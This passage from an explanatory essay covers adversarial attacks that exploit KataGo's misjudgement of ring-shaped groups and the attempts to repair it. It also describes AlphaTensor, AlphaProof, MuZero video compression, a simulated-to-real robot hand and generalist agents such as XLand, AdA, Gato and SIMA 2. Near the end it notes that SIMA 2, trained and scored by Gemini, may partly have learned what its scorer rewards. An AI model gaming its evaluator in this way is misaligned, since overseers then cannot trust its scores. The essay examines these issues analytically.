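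Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a place where the rule against repeating a board position stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This attack became much less effective as KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough repair. They trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. The final KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run. The repaired program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing about two-thirds of its games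 to the version it started from, though it was still superhuman.

As their last defence, the researchers trained a new Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses convolutional layers, and Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local test for living groups that fails on large ones. At 65,536 visits, the transformer played at about the level of the best humans, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games, again with rings. As the transformer's play improved during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

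Convolution alone therefore can't explain the weakness. The transformer was fairly small, and a deeper one might do better. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* reports that the program in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which combines convolution with a transformer, handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional one but still misjudged some. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, which all these programs have in common. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never need to build or attack a ring. If so, a new network trained the same way will tend to have the same flaw. They did not test methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024.

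### Did KataGo learn what a living group is?

These results may mean that KataGo never learned a general concept of a living group, only cues that usually go with one. Someone who has the concept checks whether the opponent can capture the group, and considers its shape only if that affects the answer. The transformer misjudged a position on a small 11 by 11 board, where Black was winning but it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

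The repaired networks handled the rings they had been trained on, but changing a ring's size, its position or the stones inside it could make them fail again. People, by contrast, see all the rings as a single problem, and anyone who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat the rest.

Some of what the networks learned did carry over to a new attacker, however. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo but only 5% against the version that went through nine rounds, which had never played it before. The win rates in the table also make the learning look narrower than it was, because an attacker steers towards whatever mistakes remain. A program might judge 99% of new ring positions correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that had learned to produce the other 1%. To measure how far the repair generalises, researchers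 would need to test the program on ring positions that were not selected for its failures.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that KataGo has no concept of a living group. KataGo judges the groups that occur in normal play better than any person does, and if Wu is right about the liberties, one faulty step in an otherwise general procedure could produce the same failures. But its judgement of whether a group is alive can depend on an irrelevant feature, and its results in normal play showed no sign of this.

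### Average and worst-case performance

The usual defence of KataGo is that a high win rate and resistance to attack are different quantities. If w(o) is the program's win rate against opponent o, and P(o) is the probability of meeting that opponent, then:

average performance = Σ over all opponents o of [ P(o) × w(o) ]

worst-case performance = the lowest w(o) among the opponents considered

Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against ring attackers, and that one opponent in 10,000 is a ring attacker. Its average win rate is still 98.99%, but its worst-case win rate is 3%. Finding a successful attacker shows that the worst case is at least this bad. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence about the worst case, since a better search might have succeeded.

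The defence is correct, and KataGo is still superhuman under normal match conditions. In some games, good average performance may conflict with good worst-case performance, but a perfect Go player would have both, so a large gap between them is a sign of errors that don't show up in the average. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar gap in a card game, where some programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though with only one training run for each. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations a program handles badly, which takes less computation than training an attacker.

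Rings of this kind almost never arise in normal play, so a professional who uses KataGo to review ordinary games has little to fear from them. Their rarity is probably also why self-play did not correct the error. But once the method was public, an opponent could deliberately create such a ring in almost every game. A program's average results are therefore a good guide to how it will perform unless someone is choosing positions to exploit its weaknesses.

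People have blind spots too, and the comparison with KataGo is not entirely fair, because no one has trained an attacker on huge numbers of games against a professional who was unable to learn from losing. Such an attacker might well find a human equivalent of the ring. Tseng and colleagues do not need to assume that people are free of such flaws, because they ask only whether a person of ordinary skill could take over at the moment of the program's mistake and reliably do better, without knowing how the game would turn out. Against the ring attacks, an amateur could do so virtually every time.

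## Using the method outside games: algorithms, mathematical proof, video compression and a robot hand

KataGo's blind spot matters because an opponent can exploit it repeatedly. A weakness like this does much less harm when a program only has to find one good answer, which people can then check. Several research teams have used game-playing methods to search for such answers, and others have used them to control software or machinery. Each team first had to restate its problem as something like a game, with states, moves and a score.

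### Matrix multiplication as a single-player game

Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying them. If A and B each have two rows and two columns, every entry of their product C is a sum of two multiplications. The top right entry, for example, is c12 = a11 × b12 + a12 × b22. The four entries therefore take eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that seven are enough, at the cost of extra additions. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out the seven products:

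- m1 = a11 × (b12 − b22)
- m2 = (a11 + a12) × b22
- m3 = (a21 + a22) × b11
- m4 = (a12 − a22) × (b21 + b22)
- m5 = (a11 + a22) × (b11 + b22)
- m6 = a22 × (b21 − b11)
- m7 = (a21 − a11) × (b11 + b12)

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries: c11 = m5 + m4 − m2 + m6, c12 = m1 + m2, c21 = m3 + m6 and c22 = m5 + m7 + m1 − m3. If the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and those of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8), the ordinary method gives c12 = 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. Strassen's method gives m1 = −2 and m2 = 24, which also add up to 22.

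The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because each entry can itself be a block of numbers. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a game for their agent, AlphaTensor. The state of the game is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. For 2×2 matrices the grid is 4 × 4 × 4, and the positions along its three sides correspond to the entries of A, B and C. A cell starts at 1 if the product of its A and B entries is one of the terms added to make its C entry, and at 0 otherwise. Eight cells start at 1, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method.

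On each move the player writes down three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The lists describe one multiplication: u says which entries of A to add together, v does the same for B, and w says which entries of C receive the product. The game then subtracts u(i) × v(j) × w(k) from every cell (i, j, k). If the player reaches a grid of zeros in R moves, the moves must add up to the starting tensor:

T = Σ from r = 1 to R of [ u_r ⊗ v_r ⊗ w_r ]

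where ⊗ means multiplying every combination of entries from the three lists. The R moves are then a correct algorithm with R multiplications. AlphaTensor's reward is −1 per move, so shorter games score higher. If it runs out of moves before reaching zero, it receives a further penalty based on how much of the tensor remains.

The ordinary method clears one cell per move and wins in eight moves. A player who starts with Strassen's m1 clears one cell but fills three empty ones, so the count of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 10. Each of Strassen's other six products also raises the count if played first. A player who always preferred moves that lowered the count would never find the seven-move solution, so it helps to look ahead, as with a sacrifice in chess.

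### What AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found

AlphaTensor uses AlphaZero's training loop, but Google DeepMind (2022) acknowledged that the task "significantly departs from traditional games", and Fawzi and colleagues had to add a good deal. They designed a new network for tensors, which proposes a sample of moves instead of rating them all, because most matrix sizes allow more than a trillion. They also produced 5 million solved examples by adding up random sets of moves, each of which gives a tensor whose solution is already known. Training on these examples together with the real task worked much better than training on either alone.

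The same multiplication can be written in many equivalent forms. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 of them, and success in any one gave a solution to the original problem. It has to succeed only once, whereas a Go program has to play well against every opponent. A weakness in AlphaTensor's network may make it miss a better algorithm, but doesn't affect whether the algorithms it finds are correct, which anyone can check with ordinary algebra.

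Fawzi and colleagues trained one network on all sizes up to 5×5 and got better results than by training for each size separately. What the network learned about one size evidently helped with others, but it had practised on all of them, so this was not a test on a held-out size.

The 4×4 case attracted the most attention:

| Method | Multiplications for two 4×4 matrices | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
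| Ordinary method | 64 | Any numbers |
| Strassen's method at two levels (1969) | 49 | Any numbers |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Only in arithmetic with 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) | 48 | Any number system that allows division by 2 |

For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications, although it found more than 14,000 new ways of doing so. It reduced the count for other sizes, such as from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix.

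AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, instead combines language models that write code with evolutionary search, according to the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the better programs become the starting point for further changes. For matrix multiplication, it evolved programs that search for decompositions of the same tensor. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

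The lectures also credit AlphaEvolve with a 48-multiplication method for real numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic describe AlphaEvolve's method as limited to complex numbers. They derived a version that avoids complex numbers by applying a symmetry of the problem to AlphaEvolve's solution. They note in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve.

Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 other operations, mostly additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, October 2026) reduced this to 204. Based on the leading terms of the operation-count formulas, the improved method needs fewer operations than a standard form of Strassen's only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. Variants that first re-encode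 the matrices lower that threshold to a few thousand. Fawzi and colleagues had earlier addressed the gap between multiplication count and speed by adding measured running time to the reward. AlphaTensor then found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on a particular chip despite using more additions, but methods tuned for one chip did less well on another.

### AlphaProof

A mathematical proof is harder to score than a multiplication scheme because judging one usually takes an expert. AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, avoids the need for one by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small trusted program in Lean checks every step of a proof, so AlphaProof has a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute exactly.

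In AlphaProof, the state is the list of facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a line of text that tells Lean to carry out a step such as simplifying an expression. Each tactic receives a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. If two such goals need 3 and 7 more tactics, AlphaProof counts only the longer branch and scores the position at −7 rather than −10. A network with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates this score, a tree search tries the tactics, and the network learns from the attempts that Lean accepts.

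AlphaProof could not get its training problems from self-play, because mathematics has no equivalent of the starting position in chess, from which a program can reach every other position. People had written far too few problems in Lean to train on, so Hubert and colleagues adapted a Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. It produced some 80 million formal statements from about a million problems. The translations did not all have to be faithful, since AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

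AlphaProof also relied much more on human knowledge than AlphaZero did. Before any reinforcement learning, its network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The original AlphaGo similarly began by training on expert games.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on problems held out of training. The Olympiad column covers past problems other than geometry. Putnam is a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, and a TPU is one of Google's specialised chips.

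| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The zero-shot results in the first two rows show that the trained network can solve new problems of the kind it was trained on. In the last two rows, the network also trained on close variants of the test problem, so its success is partly due to that extra training. Even with the most computing power, the network solved only 20.3% of the Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

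### The Olympiad of 2024 and systems that reason in ordinary language

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested an earlier version of AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they solved all but the two combinatorics problems and earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

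Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of the wrong statement would not count. Four of these problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For those, a Gemini model guessed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before attempting full proofs. AlphaProof trained on variants of each of the three problems it solved for two to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems.

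A year later, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Google DeepMind announced in July that the system had scored 35 points, working from the official problem statements and writing its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. It was clearly more practical than the earlier system because it needed neither expert translation nor days of computing per problem. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the problems were different. The AlphaProof paper's remark that the Olympiad remained out of reach for language models was already out of date when *Nature* published it in November 2025.

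In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said that Deep Think converts each problem into a formal language and works until it has a verifiably correct proof. This description fits AlphaProof better and conflicts with what his company announced at the time.

AlphaProof still has the advantage of certainty. Once Lean accepts a proof, people only need to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant. A proof in ordinary language needs a competent reader, and Hubert and colleagues note that automatic methods for checking such reasoning usually rely on known answers or on other fallible systems. However, ordinary language can express problems for which Lean's library has no suitable definitions. Hassabis also told Manyika that current systems can solve Olympiad problems but make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone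 rephrases a question slightly. Such mistakes resemble the failures of Atari agents after small changes to a game.

### MuZero and video compression

An encoder, the program that compresses a video, can make the file smaller by storing each frame less precisely. The encoder for VP9, a format many streaming services use, sets a number from 0 to 255 for every frame, and a lower number means better quality and more data. The aim is the best overall quality within a size limit. This takes planning, because a video may start with someone sitting still and end with a football match. An encoder that uses too much data on the first half has too little left for the second.

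In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to choose these numbers. The task has no opponent, so they made the agent compete with its own past results. For each combination of video and size limit, the program kept running averages of the video quality the agent had achieved and of how far it had gone over the limit. If both the average and the new attempt were within the limit, the reward was +1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse. Otherwise, it was +1 for going over by less than the average and −1 for going over by more. This allowed easy and difficult videos to share the same reward scale.

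After training on 20,000 short videos, the agent compressed 3,062 new clips. For the same quality, the best version needed on average 6.28% less data than the encoder's own method, and it went over the size limit on 16% of test cases instead of 64%. Mandhane and colleagues switched off the tree search for this test because it would have been too slow in practice. The result is therefore evidence about the trained network as well as the learning method, but only for new videos similar to the training set, which were low-resolution clips of about five seconds.

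The 6.28% saving depends on how one measures quality. It is based on PSNR, which compares the original and compressed pixels and was also used in the agent's reward. The saving was only 1.88% under VMAF, which estimates how good a video looks to people.

### OpenAI Five and the robot hand

OpenAI, like DeepMind, reused game-playing methods. Its OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI trained the agents with Rapid, which runs thousands of copies of a simulation at once and improves the policy with PPO, one of the algorithms in the altered-Atari experiments. This method does not use tree search.

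*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes how OpenAI used its Dota training system to train a policy for a human-like robot hand. The hand had to turn a block in its palm to match a series of target orientations without dropping it. The hand's policy started from random weights, so only the learning method and its software came from Dota.

A real hand moves too slowly to practise for years, and no simulator reproduces its friction, cables and rubbery fingertips exactly. A policy that trains in one simulator may come to depend on that simulator's errors, much as the Pong agents came to depend on the opponent's paddle. OpenAI's researchers therefore changed the simulator from one practice run to the next. They varied the size and weight of the block, the friction, the strength of the motors, the delays and the errors in the sensors. In effect, the policy π learned to maximise

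J(π) = average over simulator settings ξ of [ expected total reward of π under settings ξ ]

If the settings vary widely enough, a policy that copes with all of them has a good chance of coping with the real hand, even if no single setting matches reality. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to how the block was behaving in the current run.

The researchers then ran the trained policy on the real hand without further training. Trained with all the variation, it reached a median of 13 targets in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A policy trained in an unvaried simulator reached a median of zero. Learning with the variation took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about 3 without it. A computing cluster completed the 100 years in roughly 50 hours.

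The robot hand's trained network worked in changed conditions without further training, which the Atari agents mostly failed to do. This result supports the view that narrow training explains much of the Atari agents' failure. The limits are also the same, because engineers who knew how real hands differ from simulated ones chose what to vary in the simulation. The policy could turn a block but had learned nothing about using a tool.

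### What the later systems took from AlphaGo

On the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Hassabis argued in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo had opened the way to much of DeepMind's scientific work. He recalled knowing, once the match was won, that the technology was ready for science, and said that DeepMind had since applied AlphaGo's approach in many other fields. These systems differ a great deal in what they took from AlphaGo.

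| System | Learning method | Source of training data |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | AlphaZero, adapted | Its own games, and tensors with known solutions |
| AlphaProof | Language-model pretraining, then search and RL in the style of AlphaZero | Human text and proofs, then its own attempts |
| MuZero for video | MuZero, adapted | Its own attempts at compressing 20,000 videos |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models with evolutionary search | Human text, then scores for the programs it writes |
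| AlphaFold 2 | Learning from known answers | About 150,000 measured protein structures |

The claim is literally true of AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and the video agent, which use modified versions of the AlphaZero or MuZero algorithm and were built by several of the same researchers. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaEvolve is less closely connected to the game-playing systems. It searches a huge space using a neural network and an automatic score, but it doesn't train that network by playing, and evolutionary search is much older than AlphaGo.

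AlphaFold 2 is the most famous of these systems but has the weakest technical link to the game-playing ones. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It learned mainly from structures that biologists had measured over three or four decades, and it didn't use self-play or the kind of tree search AlphaGo used.

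An average protein could take about 10^300 shapes and a Go board about 10^170 positions. Hassabis told Manyika that the same principle applies to both, with a network learning which few possibilities are plausible. The comparison is fair at that level of generality, but it also applies to many other uses of neural networks, including ones that did not develop from work on games.

AlphaGo may still have mattered to AlphaFold in other ways. The victory gave DeepMind confidence, publicity and a reason for its owner to keep paying for ambitious research. The main evidence is the recollection of people who were there, and Hassabis has an interest in presenting one success as leading to the next. No one can test what would have happened without the match. In his essay, Hassabis does not claim that any trained Go network was useful in science, and he describes the company's scientific models as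 "highly specialized".

### How many problems come with a score

Like the poker and StarCraft programs, these systems succeeded without some of the features that made Go suitable for AlphaGo Zero's method. AlphaTensor had no opponent and faced trillions of possible moves. AlphaProof's moves are lines of text. The robot hand worked without an exact simulator, although it used a different algorithm. In every case, a computer could reliably score an enormous number of attempts, with little computation for each.

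Hassabis gives much the same condition. In his conversation with Manyika, he lists three things DeepMind looks for in a problem: a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. He thinks many problems fit. The *AlphaEvolve* paper similarly covers only problems whose candidate solutions a program can evaluate.

The need to test attempts quickly rules out many problems that have a clear objective. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million practice games of chess were a laboratory experiment that took a day, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need 120 years. Language models can work with slower tests because they start with knowledge and make better guesses. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve made progress even though scoring one candidate program took about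 five hours on a single chip, which is far too long for AlphaZero's training method.

Reliability has to be judged separately for each problem. The researchers in that project recomputed the final answer in exact arithmetic because rounding errors could have inflated the score from their optimisation. A simulated score depends on the accuracy of the simulator. Google's *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* lists power grids among AlphaEvolve's uses, but claims only that it showed potential to stabilise them in simulations. An accurate score can also measure the wrong thing, as PSNR partly did for video.

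Nobody has counted how many real problems suit the method, and any count would depend on how the problems were divided up. Parts of software, engineering design, scheduling and mathematics clearly suit it, since tests, simulators or proof checkers already exist for them. Much of medicine, law, teaching and management does not, because results arrive late and have many causes, and people disagree about what they mean. Even in those fields, some smaller tasks have a clear score, such as drawing up a hospital's staff rota.

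The number of suitable problems is not fixed, because people can build a score where none existed. Lean's mathematical library took its contributors years to build, and without it AlphaProof would have had no usable way to check its proofs. Biologists measured protein structures for decades before AlphaFold could learn from them. An optimist can argue that such work only has to be done once and that language models now do some of it, as they did when they translated AlphaProof's training problems into Lean. Building a score works best where experts already agree on what counts as success and only need to write it down.

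Choosing what to work on is harder to score than solving a given problem. Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics would require AlphaProof to develop new concepts as well as solve problems, and they regard mathematical taste as an open question. Hassabis's similar test for true invention is to create a game as deep and elegant as Go. No one has written a program that can judge whether a new game is worth playing for centuries, although a program can score a game of Go in a fraction of a second.

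## Agents trained on many games at once and tested on new ones

AlphaTensor, the video agent and the robot hand's policy each learned one job, and a different job required training another network. Several research teams have tried to avoid this by training a single network on a very wide range of tasks. They then test it on tasks kept out of training. Procgen had already varied the levels of a game in this way, but the goal stayed the same in every level. The newer work varies the goal too, so the agent can't succeed by always pursuing the same one.

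### XLand, a generator of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D environment built by DeepMind. Software generates the landscape and the conditions for winning. Each world is a grid of floors and ramps containing objects in three colours and four shapes. Up to three players see the world in the first person, move around and pick things up. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or another player back to its starting place.

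A goal combines simple statements about the world, using relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. For example:

goal = (I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow sphere) OR (I see my opponent)

A player earns one point for every time step on which its goal is true, and a game lasts 900 steps. An agent that takes 300 steps to reach its goal and maintains it until the end scores about 600. Hide and seek needs only two short goals, one for the seeker to see the hider and one for the hider to stay unseen. The agent receives its own goal but does not see its reward, so it must judge from the screen whether it has succeeded.

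A grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10^16 landscapes, and the relations yield more than 10^18 goals. These numbers overstate the variety of the tasks, since a goal that mentions a purple sphere instead of a yellow one requires the same skills. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games. For testing, Stooke and colleagues held out 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different sets of co-players, and 42 tasks they designed by hand.

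Variety alone was not enough, because most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The training software gave an agent a task only if random play scored poorly on it and the agent reliably beat random play but rarely scored highly. The tasks became harder as the agent improved. When the researchers removed this filter in one experiment, performance fell by about 65%.

The highest possible score differs between tasks, so Stooke and colleagues compared each result with a reference, the best score that a mixture of their trained agents had achieved. The final agent reached at least 82% of the reference on nine-tenths of the test games, and its median was 112%. It earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible even for people, for example because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something. But "some reward" can mean one point out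 of 900, so the 95% figure shows only that the agent rarely failed completely.

The hand-designed tasks show more clearly how the agent handled new situations. In one, it had to reach an object on a ledge with no ramp, a situation the training software never generated. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may simply move objects around when it has no better option. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the agent stole the yellow sphere its opponent was holding but did not look for the purple sphere, which would have countered yellow.

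Further training on a new XLand task for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes of computing, raised scores sharply on tasks where training from scratch often failed altogether. Transfer between board games was much less reliable. One likely reason is that all XLand tasks share the same controls, objects and physics, so much of what the network has learned about moving and carrying things still applies in a new game.

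### AdA and learning within a few attempts

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an XLand agent called AdA to improve over repeated attempts at a new game, as people often do. They added rules to XLand under which objects transform each other. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube that come near each other might vanish and leave a purple cube. When the rules are hidden, the agent has to discover them by experiment. The extended XLand has more than 10^40 possible tasks, and AdA's training drew on a pool of 25 billion.

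AdA plays each task several times in a row. Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and the objects then return to their starting places. AdA's memory of earlier trials remains until the task changes. Suppose it needs a purple cube but doesn't know which two objects produce one:

1. In the first trial it brings two objects together, and they vanish without leaving a cube. Its memory now contains what it saw, what it did and the reward it received.
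2. In the second trial the same network takes in this longer record, gives a low probability to the pair that failed, and tries another pair, which works.
3. In the third trial it goes straight to the right pair and has more time left to collect reward.

The weights stay the same throughout. Training had adjusted them over episodes of one to six trials, which favoured weights that made good use of earlier attempts. They therefore contain a procedure for learning, while the memory holds what AdA has found out about the current task. Bauer and colleagues measure the benefit of the extra attempts by comparing two scores:

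adaptation = score in the last of k trials − score when AdA gets only one trial

Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. The researchers also gave 30 hand-designed tasks to AdA and a group of people. Both improved from trial to trial, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the people did. The human players reported a delay in the controls, so the speed of improvement is more informative than the final scores.

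People could solve Spacer Tool, a task in which the player must use one object to move another, but AdA failed. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had little practice at them even after 25 billion training tasks. CoinRun's agents had a similar problem when the coin was in a new place.

AdA also stopped improving after about 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained it on up to 24 trials per task and gave it a longer memory, it continued to improve over episodes of more than half an hour, so even its ability to learn depended on how much repetition its training included.

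AdA learns a new task in minutes, but only after 100 billion training steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 decisions a second. Chollet's formula would count what the network learned in that training against it. An engineer with thousands of similar tasks might still consider the training worthwhile, because it happens only once.

### Gato and the difference between many tasks and new tasks

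In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Gato on tasks with far less in common than XLand's, which all take place in the same kind of world. Gato uses the same 1.2 billion weights to play Atari games, explore 3D mazes, stack blocks with a real robot arm, describe pictures and hold conversations.

Gato can do this because its designers converted everything into tokens. Words become tokens in the usual way for a language model, images become small patches, and each button press or joint movement becomes a number. The network then learns to predict the text and the actions in recorded sequences:

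loss = − Σ over text and action tokens of [ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ]

Gato learned by imitating recordings, most of which came from RL agents that had each mastered one task. It did no trial and error of its own.

Gato performed more than 450 of its 604 control tasks at over half the level of the specialist it had imitated, with random play counted as zero. It at least matched the average human score on 23 of 51 Atari games. But Gato had trained on all of these tasks, and by default it received part of a successful demonstration before it started. Like the original Atari results, these scores don't measure how well the network handles an unfamiliar game.

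To test transfer separately, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared four starting points for each task: pretraining on all the data, pretraining on tasks of the same family, pretraining on text and images alone, and random weights.

Pretraining on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated robot assembly task. Pretraining on only text and images didn't help with the pole and made performance on the assembly task worse. In a 3D maze, practice in other mazes was enough for a nearly perfect score, but text and images also helped, perhaps because the mazes look somewhat like photographs.

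In the Atari game Boxing, the network that started from random weights did better than all the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suggest that this is because the game's images look too different from the pretraining data. However, that data included dozens of other Atari games, so even practice on games for the same console did not help Gato learn Boxing.

These results are central to a dispute over the word "generalist". A sceptic can say that Gato is a collection of specialists stored in one network, and that 604 separate networks with a switch between them would perform as well. A defender can reply that a single network must be able to hold many skills before those skills can help each other, and that they did help on some held-out tasks.

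The 2022 evidence on Atari favours the sceptic. A network that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari games beat the human score on 44 of them, almost twice as many as Gato did. They thought a larger network or a different training method might close the gap between Gato and its specialist teachers. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) similarly concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one model across tasks, but expected more of later, larger systems.

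### SIMA 2

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced DeepMind's next generalist agent, SIMA, which carries out short natural-language commands in commercial video games and research simulations. SIMA transferred some basic skills to games held out of training, but it still failed at many tasks. Its vocabulary was limited because it had learned language only from the instructions in its game recordings.

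Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) built the agent SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models. The agent sees the same screen as a human player and writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It trained in seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*, and in three research simulations.

Most of the training data was recordings of people playing, paired with written instructions. The researchers mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data so that the model would keep its other abilities. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of recordings, to show how an instruction leads to a plan and then to key presses. Finally, the researchers trained the agent with RL on tasks with a verifiable reward.

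In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced players. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources. These tests began from saved positions that were not in the training data.

The stronger test used two games that were not in SIMA 2's game training, *Minecraft* and *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above the first SIMA's in both games. In *Minecraft*, it completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task tested, while the first SIMA completed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider.

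People who had never played *Minecraft* or *ASKA* succeeded on about 19% of the sampled *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of the sampled *ASKA* tasks. Bolton and colleagues describe SIMA 2 as approaching the level of these first-time players. They counted only people's first attempts, because after two or three tasks people had learned enough about the game that they were no longer beginners. People tended to fail by running out of time, while the agent failed by searching in the wrong places. So the comparison is reasonable for a first encounter with a game, but it doesn't measure how quickly people learn from that encounter.

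The researchers also tried SIMA 2 in more unusual settings. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, while a person gave it instructions. In realistic landscapes and streets generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that creates interactive worlds, it found its way to places the researchers named. They selected these cases as demonstrations and did not measure how often the agent succeeds.

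### Practice without human players

Bolton and colleagues then let SIMA 2 practise in *ASKA* without any human recordings of the game. One Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. At first, the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it succeeded on every task in the set, and its average score was higher than that of people with several hours' experience.

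This is a success for the learning method, but *ASKA* was no longer a held-out game once the agent had practised in it. Gemini also supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini rewards. A separate trial, in which a person gave the agent instructions for an hour, provides some independent support. The practised version built a shelter, and the original didn't get nearly as far.

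A test in environments generated by Genie 3 is more informative about transfer. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, and its scores then rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Gemini again scored the tasks. Most of them involved finding and walking to something, so the result covers a narrow range of skills.

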